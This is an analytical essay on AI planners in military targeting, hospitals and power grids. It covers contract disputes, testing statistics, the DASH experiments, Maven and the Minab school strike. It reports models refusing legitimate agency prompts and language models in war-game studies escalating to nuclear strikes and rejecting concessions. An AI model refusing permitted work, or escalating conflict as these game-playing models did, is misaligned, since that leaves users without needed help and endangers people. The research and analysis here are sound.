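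OpenAI's full agreement with the Pentagon is still not public. The Intercept (2026) noted in March that outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI's promised exclusion of intelligence agencies such as the NSA was binding. A document released later defined OpenAI's "Mission Models" as having "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the phrase. The Pentagon's lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The agreement for classified networks has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted its text.

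### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how the armed forces use lawful tools. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of an essential product. This seems right where the limits are vague. A commander who has to guess what a company means by "mass surveillance" may avoid useful, harmless work or learn the company's interpretation at a bad moment.

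A company's refusal to sell for one purpose does not usually stop the government from pursuing that purpose. The Pentagon, for example, had an agreement with OpenAI on the day of the deadline. A refusal is more likely to stop the government when only one company can do the job. Among developers of the most advanced models, Anthropic was the first to work on classified networks, so the Pentagon had some reason to worry about depending on it.

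Anthropic argues partly that a lawful use may not be a reliable one. An army may lawfully drive a truck through a river, but the manufacturer may know that the engine floods at 60 centimetres. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposed limits came from knowledge of how the models behave and fail. On that reasoning, a limit should end when the model is reliable enough. The contract should therefore name the test and say who runs it, so that the supplier cannot keep a limit for moral reasons while presenting it as technical.

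The reliability argument supports excluding autonomous weapons better than it supports excluding surveillance. Amodei worried that Claude might collect too much, but he also objected that the law had not kept up. Congress has a better claim than a company to decide what surveillance the law should allow. Until it does, a company can decline to sell for surveillance, and the government can buy from someone else.

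### Suspending service during an operation

Suppose a headquarters is using an AI planner to evacuate 600 civilians from a city under fire. On the second day, the supplier learns that another unit is using the same service to direct drones that attack without human approval. The contract prohibits this use and allows the supplier to suspend service after a breach.

The argument for leaving the decision to an elected government is strongest here. A supplier that switches everything off may strand the civilians, and it probably cannot see enough of the operation to know whether it will. According to The Intercept, Amodei said he did not know whether his company's tools had been used in an air strike that killed schoolchildren in Iran. People with so little information should not decide alone when to switch off an operation's planning system. But this does not entitle the government to ignore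 a limit it agreed to.

The reliability argument supports stopping the drones, because every further hour could kill someone wrongly, but not the evacuation, which the planner may be handling well. A better contract would let the supplier demand a halt to one prohibited use while everything else continued. It would name an official who can be reached at any hour, has authority to stop that use, and must answer the supplier in writing. If the official refused, the supplier could end the contract after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, and refer the breach to an inspector or a court. This gives the supplier less power than a switch would, and some people might die before anyone enforced the limit, but it prevents a company with only a partial view of a war from interrupting all of it.

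The technical arrangement determines who can stop the service, whatever the contract allows. Anthropic could not shut down a deployed model. OpenAI says it runs and updates its own safeguards in the cloud, so it could probably block requests during an operation, unless the redacted section on oversight prevents this. If it could, the Pentagon gave OpenAI more power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had, even though the Pentagon had said it feared Anthropic having that power.

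### What hospitals and utilities should secure

A hospital can lose its planner because of a dispute between its supplier and someone else, for example over weapons. After Trump's order, the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large network of hospitals, suspended access to Claude on 3 March, while the Pentagon had six months to make the change. Every customer lost two of Anthropic's models after the government's June order. A penalty clause would have helped little in either case, because a hospital needs a working planner, or staff who can manage without one, more than it needs a refund.

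Public buyers can start from the EU's model contractual clauses for AI, which a procurement network supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. The clauses are attached to an ordinary contract and come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. They cover risk management, technical documentation, logs, human oversight and audits, but not liability, payment or intellectual property, which the buyer has to negotiate separately. They predate the Omnibus, so buyers need to check any dates and definitions taken from the AI Act.

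The buyer should name the exact model version in the contract and require notice before the supplier changes it. The notice period has to be longer than the time the buyer needs for testing. If a hospital needs six weeks to test a new version and the supplier gives 30 days' notice, the hospital will spend about 12 days either without a planner or with one it hasn't finished testing. Urgent security repairs need a shorter notice period and a right to return to the old version if the repair causes trouble. A utility should also ask to receive updates as files that its own engineers install, because a permanent remote connection for the supplier would undo the benefit of letting data flow only out of the plant.

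The buyer should specify the model's safeguards as well as its version. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix this, and nothing in the record of the district court in California suggests that the agency was dissatisfied. If a hospital's planner refuses a question about a dangerous drug at night, the hospital may not be able to wait days for a fix. Before signing, it can give the supplier a list of legitimate but sensitive requests and make payment conditional on the planner handling them successfully.

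The contract should limit the longest single interruption as well as total downtime, because a guarantee of 99.5 per cent availability allows nearly 44 hours of failure a year (0.005 × 8,760), which could all fall in one weekend. If the supplier wants to suspend service over an unpaid bill, it should have to give notice and keep safety-related functions running until the dispute is settled. The buyer also needs its data, settings and logs in a form that another supplier's software can read, and help with the transfer for several months after the contract ends.

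Many suppliers limit their liability to one year's fees. If a hospital pays £200,000 a year and a planning error leads to a £3 million claim, the hospital or its insurer may have to pay the other £2.8 million. A supplier cannot reasonably insure every decision a hospital makes with its software, but it can accept a higher limit for injuries caused by faults it knew about and didn't disclose, changes it made without notice, or safeguards that did not work as described. The hospital would remain responsible for its staffing, its data and its choice of objective. Without complete logs, the two parties may be unable to prove which of these caused the injury.

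A small hospital has little power to negotiate with a large AI company and will often buy from an intermediary that builds a planner on the company's model. The intermediary may promise 12 months' notice of changes while its own contract with the AI company guarantees only 60 days. The hospital should ask to see the notice terms in that contract, or require the intermediary to keep a second model ready. Hospitals and utilities can also buy in groups, which gives them a better chance of getting terms that none could get alone.

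## Testing a planner before it is used

A good contract gives the buyer a fixed version of the planner and enough access to test it, but the buyer still has to decide what to test. Reading a few plans to see whether they look sensible is not enough, because language models can easily write sensible-looking plans that do not work. An example is the distribution company's switching planner, whose task was to isolate section 2 of a line for repair by opening switches P and Q, then to supply section 3 from substation B by closing switch T.

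| What to test | How the company could test it | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Can people or equipment carry out the plan? | Run it in a simulator and confirm that each switch exists and starts in the assumed position | Whether the simulator matches the real network |
| Does it meet the goal? | Confirm that section 2 ends up dead and section 3 has power | Whether the goal was the right one |
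| Does it respect the limits? | Search every plan for T closing while Q is closed, and for more than 10 megawatts at substation B | Limits that nobody wrote down |
| How does it respond to false or missing data? | Freeze one reading, delete another, and see whether the planner stops and asks | Faults that nobody thought of simulating |
| How do people perform with it? | Plant errors in some plans and count how many the engineers catch during a normal shift | How they perform after six months without an error |

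In a test with a frozen reading, section 3 might use 2 megawatts at noon and 4 in the evening, while substation B already carries 7. The tester freezes section 3's reading at 2 and asks for an evening plan. If the planner uses the frozen figure and supplies section 3 from substation B, it calculates a load of 9 megawatts there. The true load would be 11, which is over the limit, but the plan would pass every check that relies on the same reading. A better planner would detect that the reading had not changed for hours.

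Software can check overnight whether thousands of plans are feasible, meet their goals and stay within limits. Testing the engineers who approve the plans takes up their working time, so buyers are more likely to skip it, even when that approval is the main safeguard. Buyers should also set the pass mark before they see any results, or they will be tempted to accept whatever score the planner gets.

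### How many trials are enough

Errors add up over a long plan. If each of twenty independent steps succeeds 99 per cent of the time, all twenty will succeed only about 82 per cent of the time. For all twenty to succeed 99 per cent of the time, each step has to succeed about 99.95 per cent of the time.

Showing that a failure rate is low takes many trials. If a planner's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. Claiming less than 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester needs about 470 trials to claim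 less than 1 per cent.

Even a failure rate of 0.1 per cent may be too high, because a hospital that adopts 1,000 plans a month would expect about one failure a month.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, and testers can easily violate this assumption. Running ten scenarios thirty times each gives 300 trials, but a planner that handles a scenario once will probably handle it again, so the tester has learned about little more than ten cases. Ten cases without a failure show only that the planner fails in fewer than about 26 per cent of scenarios.

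The result also applies only to the conditions of the test. Suppose a bed planner fails on 0.5 per cent of days when its data are complete and on 20 per cent of days when some are missing. If data are missing on one test day in a hundred, the overall failure rate is about 0.7 per cent. The same planner would fail on about 10 per cent of days during a cyberattack that removed data on half of them.

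After a model update, earlier test results no longer describe the system in use. The new version probably behaves like the old one in most cases, but nobody knows where it differs until someone reruns the tests. The buyer should keep its test cases and rerun them after any change to the model, its instructions or its tools. It should also keep some of them secret from the supplier, who could otherwise tune the planner to pass them.

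### The DASH experiments

Some of the most detailed public figures on AI-generated military plans come from DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of three experiments that the US Air Force ran in 2025. After the first experiment, the Air Force claimed that AI had made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

In DASH-2, six companies and one military team had two weeks to build tools that choose the best available weapon for an identified target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reported that the tools produced results in under ten seconds and were about as accurate as people.

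Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the Air Force programme behind the experiments, gave reporters a less flattering account. He said staff had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and AI tools ten in about eight seconds, but not all of the AI's plans would have worked. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather. Claude blamed the errors on the two-week schedule and expected later tools to do better.

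These accounts are compatible, because people may have made just as many mistakes. Still, General Claude wanted a human to check that the plans were viable, and the number of plans makes that difficult. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. According to the official account, 70 per cent of recommendations were valid in one case, and one change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 90 of the 300 solutions would be wrong. An officer who spent one minute checking each of the 300 would need five hours for a single problem. A tool that showed only its three best solutions would serve a commander better, but someone would have to test how well it ranks solutions.

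DASH-3, in September 2025, produced the most striking result. Officers from the United States, Canada and Britain took part, and the problems included rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting navy ship. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, gives these figures:

| | People | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Time to generate courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under a minute |
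| Share judged viable and tactically valid | 48 per cent | 97 per cent, for the best tool |

The comparison is less favourable to AI than it looks. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, gave several reasons in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026). The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under time pressure. Most participants had trained for air operations, and one relatively junior participant had no experience with electronic warfare. The participants had about 20 pages to read beforehand and often forgot or misremembered details. The company behind the best tool, by contrast, had cleaned up all the data and adjusted the spreadsheets so that its software could read them.

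The experiment therefore shows that well-prepared software can beat stressed people at an unfamiliar task, which is useful to know because staffs face such conditions in war. It does not show how the software would compare with an experienced staff or handle the messy data of a real headquarters. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can execute.

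The 97 per cent is also the highest score among several tools. On a short test of seven equally good tools, one will come out ahead by luck, so the Air Force would need to retest the winner on new problems. The uncertainty also depends heavily on the number of plans tested, which the published accounts do not give. If 29 of 30 plans were valid, the true rate could be anywhere from about 83 to nearly 100 per cent, whereas 291 of 300 would narrow the range to about 94 to 99 per cent.

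The DASH simulations also could not fully include weather, although DASH-2's tools had made errors involving it. In DASH-3, organisers introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. The good score is therefore weak evidence that developers have fixed the kind of error General Claude described.

First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant who was sceptical at first, said that some of the AI's outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Tests should next measure how well officers turn such drafts into sound plans. DASH-2 compared people working alone with people using the tools, but the headline figures from DASH-3 compare people with software.

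### The 36 per cent claim

The title of Scale AI's e-book cites a 36 per cent saving. The figure comes from independent testing by "a leading defense research organization", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises Breaking Defense's description of the book. Planning teams reportedly completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster, and their work was at least as good as that of control groups.

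The use of control groups is encouraging, but the summary omits the name of the research organisation, and the test itself does not appear to be public. Without access to the test, a buyer cannot find out how many teams took part, who judged quality, or whether the judges knew which teams had used AI. The number of teams is especially important because some staffs are faster than others.

The e-book's title also overstates the result. Mission analysis, in which a staff works out what its orders require and what obstacles it faces, is only one step of planning. If it takes a fifth of the total time, doing it 36 per cent faster shortens the whole process by about 7 per cent. A headquarters considering Thunderforge should ask Scale AI for the full test report. It could also run its own trial, with several teams doing similar tasks with and without the agents.

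The US Army's staff college has tried something similar with Palantir software. *Enhancing Mission Analysis*, an article from April 2026, describes an experiment that compared an ordinary staff of 14 students with two students who used specialised AI agents. One team on each side is too few to establish that two people with agents can do the work of fourteen, which would save far more than 36 per cent. The two students may have been unusually able or the fourteen badly organised, and a smaller team spends less time on meetings with or without AI. The college could separate these effects by adding a two-person team without agents and repeating the exercise with other students.

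### War games and escalation

DASH tested whether plans were workable, but a workable plan can still start a larger war. Researchers have studied this risk by having language models play national leaders in simulated crises.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which a single language model ran eight fictional countries. Over 14 simulated days, each country chose among 27 actions ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers scored each action for escalation, from −2 for a step towards peace to 60 for a nuclear strike. They tested five models of the time, running each one ten times in each of three scenarios.

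All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant move towards peace over the rest of the game. In some runs the escalation score rose by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in these jumps. In the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. It made nearly 600 choices per game, of which 0.2 per cent were nuclear actions, an average of 1.2 per game. GPT-4 and Claude 2 took none. These models are now several generations old, and Rivera and colleagues called their results a proof of concept, not a full evaluation.

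*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated part of the study with a small model from the French company Mistral and found that small changes in set-up made a large difference. Adding an instruction to think about de-escalation before acting cut the average score by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear actions. Reducing the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to almost zero cut the score by 48 per cent.

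Elbaum and Panter show that users can reduce escalation with fewer than 50 extra words, at least with the model they tested. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But they did not measure whether the countries still achieved their other objectives, and a model that always conceded would also score well. If so few words can reduce escalation, others can presumably increase it. A headquarters therefore has to test the planner with the exact instructions and settings it will use, and treat a change to either like a model update.

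In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Small random accidents sometimes made an action more aggressive than the model had chosen, and only that model knew it was an accident.

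At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident escalated a lesser nuclear attack or threat by GPT-5.2.

The effect of deadlines is more relevant to testing. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four to the other models. In games with one, it won six of eight, and its typical peak of escalation rose from nuclear posturing to threatening a strategic strike. A tester who had used only the games without deadlines would have called GPT-5.2 cautious. Payne concedes that only some scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios may have caused part of the change.

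The rules also favoured aggression. After each turn, the side that had escalated further generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. Models could see the results of earlier turns, so some of what looks like recklessness may have been good play. The results are still relevant, because a real planner may also have an objective that rewards escalation, but the 95 per cent figure is a poor estimate of what the same models would do under other rules.

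A broader objection is that playing a leader in a game is different from advising one. A real commander can reject the advice, and staff can ask for alternatives. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that the King's College games offer "limited insights into real-world escalation dynamics", and describes research with more concrete scenarios, including a US-China conflict over Taiwan in 2030. A War on the Rocks critique praises Payne's design but rejects the claim that it proves AI will necessarily create new paths to escalation.

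Payne told Axios that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions, though he doesn't claim that anyone is about to let a chatbot launch missiles. That influence is a fair reason to study how models behave. But it doesn't establish that a model's choices in a game predict its advice to military staff, and running more games of the same kind can't settle that question.

A headquarters can test a planner's advice directly by giving it a crisis from a past exercise and asking for five courses of action, then repeating the request with a deadline added and every other fact unchanged. If the peaceful options disappear, the staff has found a problem, whether or not the model would behave the same way when playing a fictional president. The staff should also repeat each request many times, because research cited in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) found that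 models' decisions in a crisis can change when someone rewords the prompt or runs it again. Experienced officers should answer the same questions so that the staff can compare their answers with the planner's.

### Trial runs in a hospital and on a grid

Hospitals can test software in shadow mode, running it silently on live data, as Kaiser Permanente plans to do with the heart-failure agents. The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto did this with a program that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. The program was not a planner, but the result is a useful warning.

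On stored data, the program had scored 0.90 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. On new patients, its score fell to 0.50. The team found changes in the patients' ages, the image format and the mix of left and right kidneys affected. After they corrected for these changes, the program scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on new data, according to results they published in 2022. If doctors had relied on the original version, the hospital would have discovered the problem only after it had affected patients' care.

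A silent trial is less informative for a planner, because a planner's choices affect the situation it faces next. Suppose the bed planner runs silently and would have given today's bed to Mr Lee, but the staff give it to Mrs Khan. Tomorrow the planner starts with Mrs Khan already in bed, so the trial never shows that she would have waited all week under the planner's choices. To find that out, the hospital needs a simulation that replays past admissions and carries the effects of the planner's decisions from one day to the next. A sensible order would be a simulation, then a silent trial, then use on a few wards where staff can override the planner.

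Grid operators rely more on simulation, since they cannot risk a blackout to see how an agent responds. RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid, has held public competitions in which AI agents operate a simulated network. An agent can rearrange connections inside substations or change the output of power stations, and its run ends if the network collapses. In one 2020 competition, a simulated opponent also disconnected lines without warning. This tests whether an agent's earlier choices have left the network unable to survive a fault, which a replay of ordinary days would not show.

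Simulated time is easy to produce, but testers need a lot of it. If an agent ran the network for 24 independent simulated weeks without a blackout, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of a blackout would be about 12 per cent a week, or about six blackouts a year. The simulator may also leave out real problems, such as a switch that sticks or a crew that reports the wrong position. An operator should therefore follow the simulation with a period in which the agent only makes proposals, and compare each proposal with what the engineers did.

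### A common framework for the Pentagon

Each of these tests used its own tasks and definition of success, so a buyer cannot compare a tool from DASH with an agent from Thunderforge. In the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress directed the Pentagon to develop standardised frameworks for assessing models and to set up senior governance for advanced AI, according to the Modern War Institute essay by Burak Oktenli. A common method would especially help small programme offices, which have little expertise in testing language models.

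But testing a model does not test the whole planner. In DASH-3, part of the best tool's score came from how its developers had prepared the data, and Elbaum and Panter more than halved a model's escalation score without changing the model. If the Pentagon approved a model once and let every headquarters build on it, the approval would not cover the instructions and tools each one added, or the staff who used them. The framework should therefore make each programme office test the complete planner with its intended users, and publish the number of trials, the share that failed and the version tested. It should also state which changes require a new test.

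## Making human approval effective

A planner that passes every test will still propose some wrong plans, and most organisations rely on a person to catch them, but that person may be unable to. In *The Life Cycle of AI in the Military Domain (Part 2)*, a talk at UN discussions in Geneva, Bode (2026) describes "nominal human control", in which people appear to carry out legal, safety and ethical checks but lack the time, information or mental capacity to do so.

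An approval is a decision only if the person giving it could realistically have refused. The person therefore needs:

- time to examine the proposal;
- information that doesn't come from the planner or from the data it used;
- the competence to judge the proposal;
- the authority to refuse it;
- no penalty for refusing.

An experienced engineer with enough time and an accurate network diagram may still approve a bad switching plan if refusing it means explaining the delay to an angry manager. The penalty for refusing can be as small as extra paperwork. The Pentagon's September memorandum on counter-drone weapons, for example, requires anyone who rejects a request to sign an explanation. An organisation that wants reasons for refusals could also ask for reasons for a random sample of approvals, so that approving is not always less work.

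Refusal rates can show that an approval step has stopped working. If 5 per cent of a planner's proposals are wrong and its reviewers refuse 0.5 per cent of all proposals, they approve at least nine in ten of the wrong ones, even if every refusal is correct.

### Three minutes for each proposal

Suppose two reviewers work an eight-hour shift without breaks and divide the planner's proposals between them. They have 960 minutes in total. If 5 per cent of the proposals are wrong, the results look like this:

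| Proposals | Minutes for each | Wrong proposals | Get through if reviewers catch 60% | Get through if reviewers catch 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3.2 | 15 | 6 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 50 | 20 | 40 |

Reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of errors when they have less time. If we assume that 5 per cent of proposals contain an error, and that reviewers catch 60 per cent of errors at three minutes per proposal and 20 per cent at under a minute, then going from 300 proposals to 1,000 raises the number of missed errors from 6 to 40. That is an almost sevenfold increase in missed errors for slightly more than three times the workload.

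Reviewers can also divide their time unevenly. If they spend one minute on each of 250 routine proposals, they have 710 minutes left for the other 50, or about 14 minutes each. This works only if there is a reliable way to pick out the 50. The planner's own sorting is not enough, because a planner that has mistaken a school for a barracks will class that proposal as routine.

### How people respond to wrong advice

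Researchers have measured automation bias in several settings, though seldom among soldiers. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published one of the largest experiments in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then saw advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and that overreliance levelled off among those who knew most.

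This suggests that a short introductory course could make staff more trusting without making them better reviewers. But the participants were members of the public, and their mistakes harmed no one. Trained officers should be better at identifying aircraft. They also answer to superiors and work to deadlines, which the experiment left out.

Doctors are a closer comparison because they are trained for the task. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues reported a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. The doctors worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 85 per cent in the group with sound advice, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors did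 no harm on the other three cases, the gap on the cases with wrong advice was about 28 points.

In an earlier experiment, published in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20 per cent right and the most experienced about 45 per cent. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which may have taught the radiologists to trust the rest, much as months of good plans from a new AI system would teach its users to trust it.

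These two results probably carry over fairly well to hospital staff, and less directly to a headquarters or control room. Paper cases remove the distractions of a ward, but also the patient, whose appearance might have warned the doctor. Both studies used far more errors than a planning system in service should make, and reviewers who rarely meet an error may be less alert to one. The awareness of automation bias expected under Article 14 of the EU AI Act may not be enough, since 20 hours of AI training did not protect the doctors in Pakistan.

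Anthropic reported in 2026 that, in ordinary use, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. Users may have been rubber-stamping requests, or they may have reviewed them carefully and found that 93 per cent were sound. It is impossible to tell which without knowing the error rate. Other data from the company show that experienced users supervise differently. New users let the agent act without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions and experienced users in more than 40 per cent, but experienced users also interrupted it more often.

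A commander cannot undo a strike, whereas programmers can undo most of what a coding agent does, so it may be sensible for them to stop approving each step. Officers could still fall into the same habit, because after clicking through hundreds of harmless requests for logistics data, they will see a similar button when the planner proposes a target.

### Maven in the Iran war

Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, put a heavy load on the approval process. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, Pentagon AI chief Cameron Stanley said that US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System in strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. There were more than 1,000 on the first day. Central Command, which ran the campaign, had many more than two reviewers and chose some of the targets beforehand, so these figures don't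 show how long anyone spent on each target.

According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the software combines drone video, satellite images, radar and other sources on one map. Computer-vision models mark possible targets with yellow boxes, and analysts are responsible for checking these labels. A user can then select a target, compare the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same screen.

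Claude was part of Maven during the campaign, although the Pentagon has been removing it since its contract dispute with Anthropic. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders could use the combined system to list targets of a given type, such as radar stations, and rank them by importance. After an attack, it could use the damage reports to produce a new list within minutes.

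*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Generating a target could mean finding a new one or merely retrieving one that analysts had entered years before. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what its staff had used the software for in Iran.

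CSIS argues that Maven speeds up targeting without reducing rigour or the quality of judgment. Its main evidence is a series of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The comparison is much more informative about the cell's output than about its mistakes.

The new cell may also do less analysis than the 2003 one. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, recalled that before such software, people spent about 3 per cent of their time analysing data and the rest gathering it. If that held for the 2003 cell, its 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts, which is three times as many people as the new cell has. Cukor was speaking loosely, and the software does some of the analysis itself, so the ratio is only a rough guide. But a headquarters that automates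 data gathering can choose whether to spend the time saved on checking targets or on producing more of them.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to KEYT.

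There is good evidence for the basic error. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake. The school stood on land that had belonged to a neighbouring military compound. Commercial satellite images show that the school was walled off from the compound and had separate entrances by 2017, and that it had a football pitch and play markings by 2018. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

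Most of what is known about how the error went uncorrected comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. They told Bloomberg that the military still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility when staff loaded it into Maven, and that it became a recommended target for the first day. One analyst had noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database.

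The same officials said that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale intelligence. Much of the work of preparing target lists took several minutes instead of hours. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

A second account seems to conflict with the first. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". The two accounts may concern different software or different people. If both are right, one group relied on the software to warn them and got no warning, while another ignored the warnings it received.

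Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they blamed on human error in wartime. This explanation fits the later accounts better than it first appears, because relying too heavily on what a screen shows is also a human error.

*How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) goes much further, calling it "increasingly certain" that Claude, working within Maven, identified the school as a target. It cites a Substack post and a Guardian article whose headline suggests that AI was the wrong thing to blame. The claim also fits poorly with the officials' account, in which staff fed an existing military classification into the software. Claude might still have moved the site up the list. But *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express, 2026) points out that the available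 reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school.

The Pentagon's report may settle some of this. In March more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school and whether a person had verified the target, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The Pentagon does not appear to have published it. Both chambers of Congress have drafted provisions to force the Pentagon to release it.

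The legal case does not depend on AI's role. UN investigators concluded in September that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. Human Rights Watch had argued in March, in *Iran* (2026), that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

Minab also shows why the number of people who approve a target is a poor measure of control. The process normally involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. If six people each had a 40 per cent chance of missing an error, and their mistakes were independent, all six would miss it about 0.4 per cent of the time (0.4⁶). But if all six trust the same database entry and it is wrong, they will probably all miss the error.

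The Pentagon had specialists in civilian harm who might have started from different evidence, such as a map of the schools near each target. Hegseth's cuts reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one. The officials said that no specialist reviewed the site and that commanders had chosen not to involve the team in planning. Nobody knows whether a review would have caught the mistake, but these specialists look for signs like the play markings that were visible from space.

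The US Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on 16 September, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told members that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, asked for special training for targeting staff and for systems whose decisions investigators can audit.

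The witnesses came from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, so their testimony is better evidence about the general risk than about Minab. In May, the Pentagon's inspector general had provided firmer evidence of weak oversight, finding that civilian-harm staff had left or moved to other work, funding for a data platform on civilian harm had ended, and a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. The Pentagon may therefore struggle to find out how often AI-assisted strikes hit the wrong people.

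### Lavender and the twenty-second check

The Israeli army's Lavender system is the best-known earlier case. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be true, because the army was describing its rules and the officers were describing what they did in practice. Küsters and Conradie quote the Utrecht legal scholar Jessica Dorsey as saying that only about 90 per cent of the targets identified were legitimate. Confirming that a target is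 male would not reveal a civilian man among the other 10 per cent, however long the reviewer took. Reviewers need a check that can detect the system's likely mistakes and enough time to carry it out.

### Strengthening the review

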